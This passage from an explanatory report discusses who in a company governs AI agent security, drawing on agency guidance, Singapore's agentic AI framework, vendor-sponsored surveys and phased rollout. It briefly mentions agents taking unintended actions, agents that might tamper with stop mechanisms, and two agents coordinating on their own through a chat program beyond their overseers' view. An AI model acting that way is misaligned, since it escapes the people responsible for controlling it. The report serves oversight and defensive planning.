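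The agencies also want organisations to handle agent security within their existing cyber security frameworks. A company that follows this advice would give the job to its current security team rather than to a separate AI office with its own rules. That seems right for most of the table above, since sandboxes, credentials and incident response all existed before agents. But judging how a new model behaves requires knowledge that many security teams don't yet have.

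The guidance recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and that they consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task instead of automating it. Anthropic's incident-response agent might qualify, but the insurance company's agent would not, because it reads customers' files. Yet the guidance also recommends temporary credentials and human approval for high-impact actions, which a low-risk agent would rarely take. These recommendations are consistent if low-risk work is the starting point, and the agencies do recommend a phased deployment, in which the agent gains access and autonomy gradually and loses them after failures.

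Researchers, company staff and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 divided the work more finely, among model developers, agent developers, deployers and cloud platforms. For example, the agent's developer builds a stop mechanism that the agent can't tamper with, the deployer decides when to use it, and whoever controls the execution environment reverses the agent's effects where necessary.

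This division handles a change of model better. The six agencies recommend testing an agent under changed conditions, including new models, but they put this advice in a section mainly for developers and vendors. In the Singapore scheme, the model's developer announces a significant upgrade, and the deployer must then reconfirm the agent's identity and credentials. This would give the company a fixed time to repeat its review, though it wouldn't by itself show what the new model will do.

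The scheme is less clear about agents that begin working together on their own. It makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for overseeing the whole chain. But Anthropic's two agents coordinated through an ordinary chat program, and the people who run Slack for a company probably don't think of that job as supervising agents.

None of this specifies which department in a company should decide. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, has a section on allocating responsibilities inside and outside the organisation. Organisations that deploy agents should allocate responsibilities to their different teams, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*.

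### Who owns agent security in practice

Companies have no single answer to which team decides how agents log in and what they can access, or who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey on both questions by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation.

| Team | Decides on access | Answers for unintended actions |
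|---|---|---|
| Security | 28% | 28%, together with IT |
| IT | 19% | Included above |
| Development or engineering | 21% | 25% |
| Identity and access management | 9% | Not reported separately |
| Business or product owner | Not reported separately | 18% |
| The user who started the agent | Not reported separately | 6% |
| Shared, or no clear owner | 9% have no clear owner | 9% share responsibility |
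| Unsure | Not reported separately | 15% |

Security and IT together decide on agents' access in 47% of organisations but are responsible for their unintended actions in only 28%. At some companies, then, one team apparently grants the access and another is held responsible when the agent misuses it. This is risky because the team that can reduce an agent's permissions has less reason to do so.

The survey was answered online by 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Even if they were a random sample, security's lead of seven percentage points over engineering would have a margin of error of about nine points, so the survey can't establish which team most often decides. Another 18% said their organisation used no agents, and some of their answers may describe plans. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

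The survey also found that 29% were very confident they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and 33% didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed. Aembit benefits from findings like these, but they are plausible, given that Cline's staff believed they had revoked a token that still worked.

Two other surveys by the alliance asked about agents that security teams hadn't approved or didn't know about. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents and that 65% of respondents had experienced an incident involving agents in the past year. Zenity's *Enterprise AI Security Starts With AI Agents* reports that 54% had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. The alliance's accounts of its methods give the samples and sponsors:

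| Survey | Sample | Date | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and access, reported by Baron | 228 | January 2026 | Aembit |
| Unknown agents and incidents, from the Cloud Security Alliance | 418 | January 2026 | Token Security |
| Unsanctioned agents, from the Cloud Security Alliance | 445 | September and November 2025 | Zenity |

All three sponsors sell products for controlling agents, and all three helped write the questionnaires. The 82% and the 54% also measure different things. The security team may not know about an agent that an engineering manager approved, and it may know about one that nobody approved. The increase from one figure to the other therefore isn't evidence that the problem grew during the winter.

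### When approval is too slow

Security chiefs who respond to such figures by requiring central approval for every agent may make matters worse. Clinton argues that when requests are refused, employees connect agents on their own, leaving the company with no records of what those agents do and usually no way to switch them off. OpenAI likewise warns that people may turn to less governed tools when controls make legitimate work difficult.

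The argument is persuasive for personal agents, because an employee can often connect one with an ordinary login. It is weaker for agents that need a production credential, which the company can refuse to issue. It also doesn't justify approving a dangerous agent just because someone might otherwise build it in secret.

Clinton's answer to unsanctioned use is an approved platform where people can build what they need. Clinton believes that most unsanctioned use starts because the approved route is slow, so a faster route removes the motive. At Anthropic, staff who aren't engineers used Claude Code to build agents for governance, risk and compliance work, such as answering security questionnaires and flagging objectionable changes in vendors' terms. They host these agents on an internal platform where the security team can see them.

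Microsoft follows a similar policy with its own staff. Its *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes employees building everything from simple personal tools to agents for the whole company. The IT department sets rules according to an agent's type and how widely it is shared, and fills gaps through reviews. A personal agent that summarises its owner's notes therefore doesn't have to wait behind one that reads customer records.

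When agents are easy to build, people may also leave unused ones behind, like those that Arrakis found. Microsoft and OpenAI both recommend an inventory of all agents, and Microsoft cautions that central ownership needs clear decision rights. If the inventory shows that an agent has no owner, somebody must have the authority to switch it off.

Both companies sell tools for building or managing agents. Their experience shows that a large company can give its staff this freedom, but neither reports levels of unsanctioned use before and after, so it's unclear how many employees stopped using unapproved agents.

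A company with a platform also has to decide how quickly to roll out each new agent. Anthropic's default is to enable it for a small group, watch the records and then expand access. This catches common problems while the agent has few users and is easier to withdraw.

A small trial can easily miss rare failures. If twenty people each give an agent 50 tasks and nothing goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At 50,000 tasks a month across the company, that would mean up to 150 failures a month. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a failure could do. The business owner can probably expand the trial of an agent that drafts internal notes and correct mistakes as they appear. But if an agent can send customer records outside the company, even one failure may be too many, so the security team should test the enforced limits directly before more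 people get access.
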